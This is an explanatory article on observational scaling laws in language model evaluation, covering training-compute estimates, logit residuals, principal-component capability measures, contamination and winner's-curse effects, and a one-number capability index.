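# Observational scaling laws and what off-trend results say about capability jumps

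## What it means for a model to sit above a trend

An observational scaling law is a trend that researchers fit across many existing AI models, most from different developers, to predict how well a model should score on a test. The prediction can be based on the amount of computation used to train the model, its results on other tests, or its release date. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the term for such trends across public language models.

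Suppose a new model scores 60% on a test where comparable models score about 40%. Whether this is a jump depends on which models count as comparable. They might be models that took as much computation to train, models that do equally well on other tests, or models released in the same month, and the expected score can differ considerably between these groups.

### Benchmarks, compute and residuals

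*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark, roughly, as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. For language models, the dataset is usually a list of questions or tasks, and the metric is the share that the model gets right.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all later training, including instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Meta used both stages for the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which it released with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A model family is a set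 like this, with several sizes trained by one developer using much the same recipe.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D training tokens

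C ≈ 6ND.

For the largest Llama 3 model, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion training tokens comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches Meta's own figure.

Few models fit the formula this neatly. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each token, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters as N. The formula also ignores the compute used for attention over long inputs, and published estimates differ even for ordinary models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs and *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10²³. A larger discrepancy arises when a model learns from the outputs of a bigger "teacher" model. *Scaling with Collapse* lists Google's Gemma-3-12B at 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on its own, 2.46 × 10²⁴ with the compute for running the teacher, and 5.80 × 10²⁴ with the teacher's own training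 as well. The model's scores are the same in all three cases, so on a chart of score against compute, the choice of estimate moves it sideways by a factor of more than four.

Scores need a conversion too. Accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of compute tends to bend into an S. The logit, ln(p/(1−p)) for an accuracy p, turns that S into a straight line. It also reflects how much harder it is to improve when accuracy is already near 100%. An increase from 89% to 99% is a gain of 2.5 logits, compared with 0.41 for an increase from 50% to 60%.

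A model's residual is its actual score minus the score the trend predicts, conveniently measured in logits. A model is off-trend if its residual is larger than the ordinary scatter of models around the line, whatever the cause.

A model may sit above a trend because of leakage, or contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in its training data, so it can recall answers it would otherwise have had to work out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes this from tuning a model towards a benchmark without using its test questions. It reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out many test questions, with their answers, that were nowhere in its input. Marking all of those questions wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last of the four models compared. That adjustment is harsh, since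 the model might have solved some of the leaked questions unaided, but 16.6 points is enough to make an ordinary result look like a jump.

### Trends from one recipe and trends from many

In an ordinary scaling law, researchers train the models themselves. They keep the recipe fixed, vary the scale, and fit a curve. Kaplan and colleagues did this for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that it falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. For benchmark scores within a family f, a common form is

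logit(score) ≈ α_f + β_f log C,

where both coefficients belong to that family alone.

This kind of experiment is expensive. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) trained over 400 models, which very few groups could afford. According to Ruan and colleagues, scaling analyses, especially those of behaviour after post-training, often use only three to five models from one family, and the predictions then hold only for that family's training recipe.

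Researchers can fit an observational scaling law to existing models without new training runs. Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families, summarised each model by a few shared capability scores, and let the families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The larger sample covers a wider range of scales and fills in the gaps between sizes. Researchers can also include proprietary models with unpublished training compute, provided that benchmark scores exist for them.

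Using public models means giving up experimental control. When a team trains its own family of models with the same data and method and one size lands off the curve, there are few possible explanations. Public models differ in data, architecture, post-training, age and honesty of reporting, all at once. Anything that affects the score but is missing from the predictor ends up in the residual. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for one such factor, leaked benchmark data.

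### Three baselines

The first baseline is training compute, so a positive residual means that the model scored higher than models trained with similar compute usually do. What the residual includes depends on which compute the analyst counts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs each post-trained model's score with the pre-training compute of its base model. This suits the paper's purpose of finding out what a given amount of pre-training compute can lead to, but it means that everything a developer gains in post-training counts as a departure from the compute trend.

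A second baseline uses the model's scores on other benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated one capability number for each of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, then compared each score with the one this number implied. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests work with images, and Google's Gemini models did better there. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. This kind of residual reflects a model's relative strengths and weaknesses. It would be close to zero for a model that was excellent at everything, because the model's other scores would also raise the prediction. Leakage spread evenly across many benchmarks could go unnoticed for the same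 reason.

The third baseline is the release date. Ho and colleagues found that the best available models gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale and its GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached 2.51, and the difference between o3 and GPT-5 equals only about three months of progress. Measuring a jump from the previous model with a similar name, instead of from the trend, can easily make it look dramatic.

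A model can be far above a trend fitted to older models and still be on a trend fitted to its contemporaries. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models with 13 billion parameters exceed on the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. That score rose from 3% at the start of their data in 2022 to 94% at the end in 2026. A 13-billion-parameter model that scored 60% at the end of the period would be far above the early relation between size and score, but well within the range of its contemporaries. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of broad knowledge, the same estimate rose only from 15% to 52%, so an old trend would be much less misleading there. This example uses parameter count in place of compute, but the same problem arises with compute, because a new model's distance above a trend fitted to older models includes the progress that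 the whole field has made since.

### A worked example, and the trouble with picking the winner

In a hypothetical case, the trend predicts a score of 40% and the model scores 60%. The logit of 0.40 is −0.405 and the logit of 0.60 is +0.405, so the residual is 0.81 logits. If models usually scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, this model is 0.81/0.5, or about 1.6, standard deviations above the line.

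If the scatter follows a normal curve, about 5% of models lie at least that far above the trend. For a model that someone had named before the test, this would be mildly surprising. Usually, though, people notice the model because it did well. Among 50 independent models, the chance that at least one lies 1.6 standard deviations or more above the trend is

1 − 0.948⁵⁰ ≈ 0.93.

With ten models the chance is already about 42%. The best of 50 would on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the line, which here means a score of about 67%, so a top score of 60% would, if anything, be a little low. To keep the chance of a false alarm among 50 models to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 3.1 standard deviations above the line, or a score of about 76%.

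The 93% rests on assumptions that real collections of models do not quite meet. Models that different teams build on the same base share its strengths and weaknesses, so 50 of them count for fewer than 50 independent draws, which lowers the chance of a striking result. Observers also tend to look at several benchmarks, which raises that chance. The exact percentage matters less than asking how many models were considered.

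Zhang and colleagues make the same point about maxima. The expected top score rises with the number of models in a group, even if the models are no better on average, so a curve through the top scores partly reflects how many attempts people made. This is one of their reasons for fitting a high percentile.

Calling such a result "chance" can mislead because it involves two sorts of luck, the first of which is luck with the questions. On a benchmark of 200 independent questions, a model with a true accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or 0.14 logits. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects for the winner's curse, which is the tendency of the highest observed score to reflect this luck as well as ability. Its correction to the top model's score exceeded one percentage point on 7 of 14 benchmarks, and the leading group contained more than one model on 12. *A Flexible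 Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) offers another correction, which can also return a set of models likely to include the true best. Corrections of about a point matter for a close ranking, but they would not remove a gap of 20 points.

Most of the scatter in the example comes from real differences between models, so the winner may well be better than its compute would suggest and may stay better on fresh questions. But the 93% figure weakens the inference that something unusual must have happened, since ordinary variation in recipes would produce a model like this nearly every time.

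Some residuals are too large for that explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model built on Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. On the hardest MATH problems, it scored 48% and the next-best scored 8%. Both gaps exceed two logits. Zhang and colleagues suspect that isolated spikes like this can come from overfitting or leakage, since other teams usually reproduce a real improvement in method. They did not try to establish the cause of this one.

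### Candidate explanations

A model can end up above a trend for any of these reasons, and several can apply at once:

- The developer may have chosen or filtered its pre-training data better, so that the model learned more from the same compute.
- Post-training may have added more than it did for the models behind the trend.
- The developer may have specialised the model in the skill that the benchmark measures, at some cost elsewhere.
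- The developer may have trained on the kind of task that the benchmark sets without using its test questions, as Meta did in an experiment that raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 24%.
- The compute figure may leave something out, such as the cost of a teacher model or of generating synthetic training text.
- Benchmark questions or answers may have leaked into the training data.
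- The testers may have used a more favourable set-up, with different prompts or different software around the model, than they used for its rivals.
- The trend itself may be out of date, or may have the wrong shape in the range where the new model falls.
- The model may be the fortunate member of a large group, and people may be discussing it for that reason.

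## Predicting benchmark scores from a few shared capability dimensions

Models trained with almost the same compute can have very different abilities. Falcon-7B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B each took about 6 × 10²² FLOPs to train. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, Qwen1.5-4B scores 57% and Falcon-7B scores 28%, barely better than guessing among four options. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, Falcon-7B leads 78% to 72%. A single trend line from compute to MMLU score would miss at least one of these models by 14 points or more.

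Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting a model's score on a hard task from its scores on standard benchmarks. Their method uses compute only to explain the differences between models of the same family.

### From a table of scores to three numbers

The method starts with a table of the 77 base models' scores on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), Winogrande (common-sense puzzles about what a word refers to), XWinograd (similar puzzles in several languages), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Ruan and colleagues took scores from public leaderboards where they could and otherwise ran the tests themselves. They estimated the missing scores, under 1% of the table, from each model's other scores.

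Next they subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and find the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, PC-1. PC-2 is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and PC-3 captures the most of what is left after PC-1 and PC-2. PC-1 alone accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the table, and the three together account for about 97%.

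All the weights in PC-1 are positive, from 0.08 for TruthfulQA to 0.55 for GSM8K, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. PC-2 has positive weights on GSM8K (0.43) and HumanEval (0.40) and a large negative weight on HellaSwag (−0.62). A model scores high on PC-2 if it is better at mathematics and code than its common-sense scores would suggest. HumanEval dominates PC-3, with a weight of 0.83. The paper calls PC-2 reasoning and PC-3 programming, but these labels depend partly on the technique. When Ruan and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that allows only positive weights, one component combined mathematics, MMLU and programming.

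The 97% also depends on the choice of models and benchmarks, and other researchers dispute how many dimensions there are. The models range from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a factor of nearly 50,000. Larger models do better on most tests, so a range this wide would produce a strong first component even if models of equal size differed in many unrelated ways. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmark scores to have equal spread, so tests with widely varying scores have more influence on the result.

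### The three equations

Let S_m stand for the three component values of model m, B_{i,m} for its score on standard benchmark i, C_m for its training compute and Y_m for its accuracy on a harder task. The paper writes its equations for error rates. Written for accuracy, they are

B_{i,m} ≈ γ_i · S_m

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

logit(Y_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

where the dot means multiplying each component by its own weight and adding up the results.

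The benchmark equation, B_{i,m} ≈ γ_i · S_m, assumes that three numbers per model are enough to reconstruct all its standard scores. It omits anything that affects only one benchmark, such as leaked questions. It also assumes that raw scores are linear in capability, which can hold only over a limited range because weak models score at chance on MMLU and strong ones approach the maximum score on HellaSwag.

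In the compute equation, S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f, both coefficients have a subscript f because each family has its own line. The equation assumes that all members of a family turn compute into capability at the same rate. The evidence for this is good for PC-1, where the line accounts for at least 94% of the variance (R² ≥ 0.94) in the 12 families that Ruan and colleagues plot. A high R² is weaker evidence for a family like Llama-2, which has only three sizes, because a line with two free coefficients will usually pass close to three rising points. The slopes differ a great deal between families. Ten times the compute raises PC-1 by 0.52 in Llama-2 but by only 0.17 in EleutherAI's Pythia and 0.13 in Meta's older OPT. Some of that difference may come from the tests, because the OPT models stay close to 25% on MMLU at every size and so cannot show any progress there.

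The other components track compute in some families but not in others. The R² for PC-2 against compute is 0.97 in Llama-2 but 0.08 in Qwen1.5 and 0.00 in Falcon, and PC-3 is just as unrelated to compute in Qwen1.5 and Falcon. PC-2 also falls with compute in Llama-2 but rises with it in Pythia. A family's general capability can therefore follow a clear compute trend even when its balance of skills does not.

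The task equation, logit(Y_m) ≈ β · S_m + α, has no family subscript, so two models with the same three component values get the same predicted score on the harder task, whoever trained them and however much compute they used. This assumption lets researchers pool models from many developers. In practice, Ruan and colleagues add a coefficient that allows for a small score from guessing, but it makes no difference in most of their fits.

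Substituting the compute equation into the task equation gives

logit(Y_m) ≈ (β · θ_f) log C_m + (β · ν_f + α),

which is the ordinary scaling law for a single family.

A model that is off-trend in the compute equation has more or less general capability than expected from its compute, while a model that is off-trend in the task equation scores higher or lower on the harder task than expected from its other scores. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, have far more capability than usual for their compute, but the task equation can still predict their scores well because it doesn't use compute.

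The effect of leakage also depends on which questions leak. If questions from the harder task leak into a model's training data, the model will appear above the task trend. If questions from the standard benchmarks leak, they inflate the component values and the predicted score, so a model with an uncontaminated score on the harder task will appear below the trend.

### Capability in units of another family's compute

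The component values have no natural unit. To make them easier to read, Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a model from a chosen reference family would need in order to do as well. For a given task, they combine a model's components into one number,

P_m = β · S_m + α,

which is the predicted score in logits. Within the reference family, the compute equation makes P a straight line in log compute:

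P = w log₁₀ C + b.

They estimate w and b from the family's own models, then put the new model's P into this line and solve for the compute:

log₁₀ C̄_m = (P_m − b) / w.

The result, C̄_m, is the model's family-equivalent FLOPs. Ruan and colleagues use Llama-2 as the reference for base models.

In an invented example, the reference line rises by 0.8 logits for every factor of ten in compute and has an intercept of −18. A new model has P = 0.6. Then

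log₁₀ C̄ = (0.6 + 18) / 0.8 = 23.25,

so its equivalent compute is 10^23.25, or about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. If the developer actually used 5 × 10²² FLOPs, the model performs as if trained with 3.6 times its compute.

This multiplier expresses the residual as a ratio of compute. At 5 × 10²² FLOPs, the reference line gives P = 0.159, or 54% accuracy, while the new model has P = 0.6, or 65% accuracy. The gap is 0.441 logits. Dividing it by the slope of 0.8 gives 0.551, so the multiplier is 10^0.551, or 3.6.

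Because of that division, the compute equivalent depends heavily on the reference family. A gap of 0.2 on PC-1 corresponds to a factor of 2.4 in compute at Llama-2's slope of 0.52, but a factor of about 35 at OPT's slope of 0.13. Any claim that a model performs like one with a given multiple of its compute therefore needs to include the reference family. It also needs to include the task, since β and α are fitted to one task and the same model can have different equivalents on different tasks.

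Another weakness of the Llama-2 line is that it is based on only three models, trained with between 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. Some of the charts that use it run from about 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, so for most of that range the equivalent compute is an extrapolation to Llama-2 models that Meta never trained.

### Smooth curves that look like jumps

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at about chance level and larger ones suddenly do well. Ruan and colleagues point out that the studies behind this idea tested very few models. With only five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep curve can look like a sudden jump.

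To see what the curves look like with more models, they took four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, that earlier work had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. With x as the base-10 logarithm of Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, their fit for word unscrambling is

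logit(Y) = 2.00x − 6.11

and their fit for three-digit subtraction is

logit(Y) = 5.50x − 8.92.

On the word task, a model equivalent to Llama-2-7B should score about 9%, and one equivalent to Llama-2-70B, with ten times the compute, about 44%. Going from 5% to 95% takes nearly 900 times as much compute. The curve for subtraction is much steeper, rising from 5% to 95% between about 1.2 × 10²² and 1.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, a factor of 12. A developer whose next model has 12 times the equivalent compute could therefore see its subtraction score rise from 5% to 95% with both models exactly on the curve. The size of an improvement is no evidence that a model is off-trend until someone has worked out how steep the trend is at that point.

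### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

A curve that fits existing models well can still fail on new ones, so Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They estimated the components from the weaker models alone, so that the stronger ones could not influence the estimates. This split made the test too easy for arithmetic tasks, because many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores. For those tasks, the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed GSM8K from the predictors.

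The paper reports mean squared errors. The table below lists their square roots, which give the typical size of an error in percentage points. The middle column shows the errors when the same kind of prediction is made from training compute.

| Task | Typical error from compute | Typical error from three components |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 5 |
| Persian questions | 10 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 |
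| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 6 | 3 |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 19 | 7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 8 | 5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, written reasoning | 6 | 10 |

The components do better on seven of the eight. The comparison is not perfectly even, because some component fits for GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard include models whose developers never published their compute. But most of the gaps are too large for these extra models to explain.

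The errors also indicate how large a residual must be to deserve attention. A score ten points above the prediction is off by twice the typical error on word unscrambling, but by less than the typical error on three-digit subtraction.

Ruan and colleagues tested agent performance on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. They fitted the trend to weaker instruction-tuned models and held out the top scorers (OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard). The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. The trend thus predicted GPT-4's agent scores fairly well from its ordinary benchmark scores, even though OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute.

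These results are encouraging, but one test used only two models and the other used only one. When Ruan and colleagues held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the typical error rose to about 8 points and the predictions were too low. They also had to take most of the proprietary models' benchmark scores from the companies' own publications, which do not all use the same test procedure.

They used the same approach to predict how much a technique will help stronger models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without this prompting and another to scores with it:

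direct answers: logit(Y) = 1.09x − 4.77

written reasoning: logit(Y) = 2.04x − 5.53

These give 6% without written reasoning and 17% with it for a model equivalent to Llama-2-7B, and 17% and 61% for one equivalent to Llama-2-70B. The gain from written reasoning therefore grows from about 10 points to 44. Self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and combines their answers, adds only about 4 points at the smaller size and 12 at the larger. A strong model tested with written reasoning can thus score more than 40 points above a trend fitted to direct answers without any change to the model itself.

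### Where the predictions failed

BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning is the only benchmark in the table for which compute predicted scores better than the components did. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks removes some of the noise that usually spoils predictions from compute.

The results for arithmetic depend on where the researchers set the cutoff between weak and strong models. With the original cutoff, at which they considered the task trivial, predictions for three-digit subtraction were typically off by 18 points when based on components and by 5 when based on compute. The paper says that components still predict better at this cutoff, which is true of the other three arithmetic tasks in the comparison but not of subtraction.

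They also varied the dividing line systematically. Using three components gave a lower overall error than using compute in seven of eight comparisons, though one difference was negligible (0.0116 against 0.0118). The exception was Persian questions under a varying compute limit, where the components' error was about twice that of compute, and PC-1 alone did much better than either.

The worst failure was on a task in which models write words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Predictions from components were off by about 31 points, those from parameter count by 30, and those from compute by 65. Ruan and colleagues think their standard benchmarks may not cover the skill involved. If so, the task equation has no relevant input, and many models can have large residuals on such a task without anything unusual in their training.

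The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the number of components. On three-digit subtraction, the typical error was about 60 points with one or two components and 13 with three, so a component that explains very little of the variance can still be necessary for a good prediction. But adding a fourth component raised the error for GSM8K with written reasoning from 7 points to 17. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it gave the best results in most of their experiments, so the errors on the held-out models probably slightly understate the true error.

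The fitted weights are hard to interpret as causes. Expressed in terms of the original benchmarks, the formula for three-digit subtraction puts a weight of 34 on XWinograd, 20 on HumanEval and −8 on Winogrande. Skill at language puzzles is unlikely to cause skill at subtraction, and it is even less likely that the multilingual puzzles (XWinograd) would help while the English ones (Winogrande) hurt. Without GSM8K and with only weak models in the fit, the regression probably relied on whichever scores happened to rise when subtraction scores did. Programming has the largest weight on both agent benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues describe it as driving agent performance, but the regression shows only that the two are correlated.

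### Predictions made before the models existed

Researchers who already know the held-out scores can adjust a method until it fits them. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against models released later. By 1 September 2024 they had 20 new models from eight families for this check, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B.

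The formulas held up fairly well. In the updated results, the typical error from components was 6 points on word unscrambling, compared with 11 from compute. The corresponding errors were 6 and 14 on Persian questions, 11 and 25 on subtraction, and 10 and 35 on multiplication. On GSM8K with direct answers, the component error grew from 3 points to 5, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions were somewhat off. They also note a July 2024 correction that changed some numbers slightly, so the published formulas may differ a little from the original ones.

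The registered formula predicts a new model's score on a task such as word unscrambling from its scores on standard benchmarks. The model has to be run on those benchmarks first, so nobody could have used the formula to forecast, before training, how good Llama 3.1 405B would be. The paper's July 2024 revision clarifies that the predictions rest on standard benchmark scores and not on training compute. The successful check is therefore good evidence for the task equation up to that date, but it doesn't show that general capability will keep rising with compute at the old rate.

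Ruan and colleagues also tried the method on three harder benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and a new version of BIG-Bench Hard. The typical errors were 3 to 5 points, compared with 5 to 16 for predictions from compute. They fitted new curves for these benchmarks and left out benchmarks on which no existing open model did much better than chance.

Leaving such benchmarks out is reasonable, since flat scores have no trend to extrapolate, but the reported errors then apply only to tasks on which progress was already visible. Many other tasks may scale less predictably. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, an undated online article, reports that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 46 tasks and found reliable scaling in only 39% of them. On the others, scores fell with scale, went up and down, or were too noisy to show a pattern. The 39% figure is uncertain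 because, as the article points out, different observers might not agree on which plots are predictable. The figure also concerns scaling laws for individual tasks in general, not the component method.

### Which models go into the fit

Testing dozens of models on every new benchmark is a lot of work, so Ruan and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would do nearly as well. If S holds the component values of all the models and S_M those of a chosen subset M, they pick the subset that minimises

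Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹).

This quantity is proportional to the expected prediction error across all the models when the regression uses only the subset. The models in the best subsets vary widely in overall strength and skill profile. The recommended subset for a budget of 12 models combines Llama-2 and Llama-3 with the weaker Falcon models and the DeepSeek-Coder models, which specialize in coding.

On GSM8K with written reasoning, 12 well-chosen models gave a typical error of 11 points, compared with 7 for the full set of 47. In the one random selection of 20 models that the paper shows, the error was 40 points. A different random selection might have done better, but the result suggests that when a trend is fitted to whichever models were at hand, a new model may appear far off it because the trend itself is wrong.

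Extrapolating from compute within a single model family is unreliable. Ruan and colleagues tried it on two tasks each for Qwen1.5 and OPT, and in each family the prediction was accurate for only one task. They conclude that this kind of extrapolation usually requires at least five models from the same family, which many families do not have.

### Known gaps and a rival approach

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge several limitations besides leaked benchmark data. Their assumptions do not account for differences in efficiency within a model family. They tested models with worked examples in the prompt and simple techniques such as chain-of-thought, but did not study further fine-tuning or heavy use of computation when answering. They also say that their method does not directly apply to pre-training decisions, where developers need to know how changing the data or model size will affect performance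 before they have any scores.

*Sloth* (2024) comes closer to meeting that last need. It also assumes that many benchmarks share a few hidden skills, but it predicts performance from a model's parameter count and training set size, so it can make predictions for models that haven't been trained yet. Because there are few models per family, it estimates some coefficients jointly across benchmarks and families. The paper reports using the predicted skills to forecast results on coding and emotional-intelligence tasks, and how models behave when they use more computation to answer.

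A residual from Sloth therefore resembles one from the compute baseline more than one from the task equation. A model that beats the prediction has scored higher than expected for its size and quantity of training data, which might reflect better data or training methods.

The 2024 check ended just before the first reasoning models came out. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, a kind of heavy computation that the original study left out. The task equation can still predict accurately only if this training raises scores on the standard benchmarks and the harder task in the same proportions as before.

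There is some reason to expect that the relationships between benchmark scores have changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best 13-billion-parameter models improved much more on the hardest MATH problems than on MMLU-Pro between 2022 and 2026. A formula fitted to the relationship between mathematics and general knowledge scores in the early models would have predicted mathematics scores far too low for the later ones. Including GSM8K as a predictor would correct part of this error until models reach its ceiling and it can no longer distinguish between them. After that, a whole generation of models could score above the old trend for the task.

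## One-number capability indexes and the scores they fail to predict

Ruan and colleagues could calculate their components because nearly every model in their table had scores on the same eight benchmarks. Most public sets of results have many more gaps. Developers stop running a benchmark once their models score close to 100% on it, and few people run new benchmarks on old models, so two models released a few years apart may have no benchmark in common.

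Ho and colleagues deal with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. They can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks used for each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score.

### The formula behind the index

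For model m and benchmark b, the predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve that the logit straightens out. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. With a slope of 1, a model has to gain 4.4 units of capability to go from 10% to 90%. With a slope of 4, it has to gain only 1.1.

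Ho and colleagues had scores for about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. From these they estimated 253 numbers (the capabilities, difficulties and slopes) by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large estimates. They left out models with three or fewer scores, and if a model had several results from different test settings, they used the highest. The fit uses no compute figures or release dates, so any relationship found between capability and either of these was not built into the fit.

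Psychologists use a similar formula, called item response theory, to estimate the ability of exam candidates and the difficulty of exam questions together. It uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used average scores because individual answers aren't available for many benchmarks. They point out that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information.

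The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C_m − D_b unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and all slopes are halved. Without a convention for setting the scale, two fits to almost the same data could give GPT-5 very different numbers. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the slope of one benchmark, Winogrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0.

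This makes predictions for Winogrande easy to calculate. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is

σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)) ≈ 0.83.

A model with the same capability that actually scored 90% would have a residual of about 7 percentage points, or 0.60 logits.

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score 93%. The 1.05-unit difference between the two models corresponds to only 10 points on Winogrande because both are near the top of its curve. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the same difference would raise the score from 17% to 93%, and both models would still be exactly on the trend.

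The ECI uses another convention, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models or new benchmarks, even if nobody has retested that model.

### How much one number can predict

Ho and colleagues compared the predictions with the actual scores on each benchmark. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean predictions no better than giving every model the benchmark's average score. The mean squared error across all the scores was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points, and it is not unusual for a model to beat its prediction by that much.

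The predictions are least reliable for new and difficult benchmarks. When most models score close to zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. If so, the first models to do well on a new benchmark will tend to score above their predictions simply because the predictions were too low.

A single number works as well as it does because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for those of different types, although the methods notes give these two figures the other way round.

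Part of this agreement comes from the spread of release dates, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that benchmark, and that both parts have the same variance across models. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If adding older models doubles the standard deviation of the general part, its variance quadruples and the correlation rises to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, even though the tests have no more in common than before. Correlations over a long period are therefore weak evidence of how closely skills are related among this year's models.

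### Which models the index gets wrong

The residuals vary most clearly by developer. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified (code) and worse on GeoBench (images), while Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

These results are less independent than they look. A model's estimated capability is fitted to its own scores, so its residuals have to roughly cancel out. If a model has four scores on similar benchmarks and one is 20 points higher than expected from the other three, the best-fitting capability raises all four predictions by about 5 points. The unusual score then has a residual of 15 points instead of 20, and the other three appear to be 5 points too low. A model that scores above its prediction on code must therefore score below it on something else. But the fit alone doesn't explain why several Claude models fall short on images, or why Gemini models show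 the opposite pattern.

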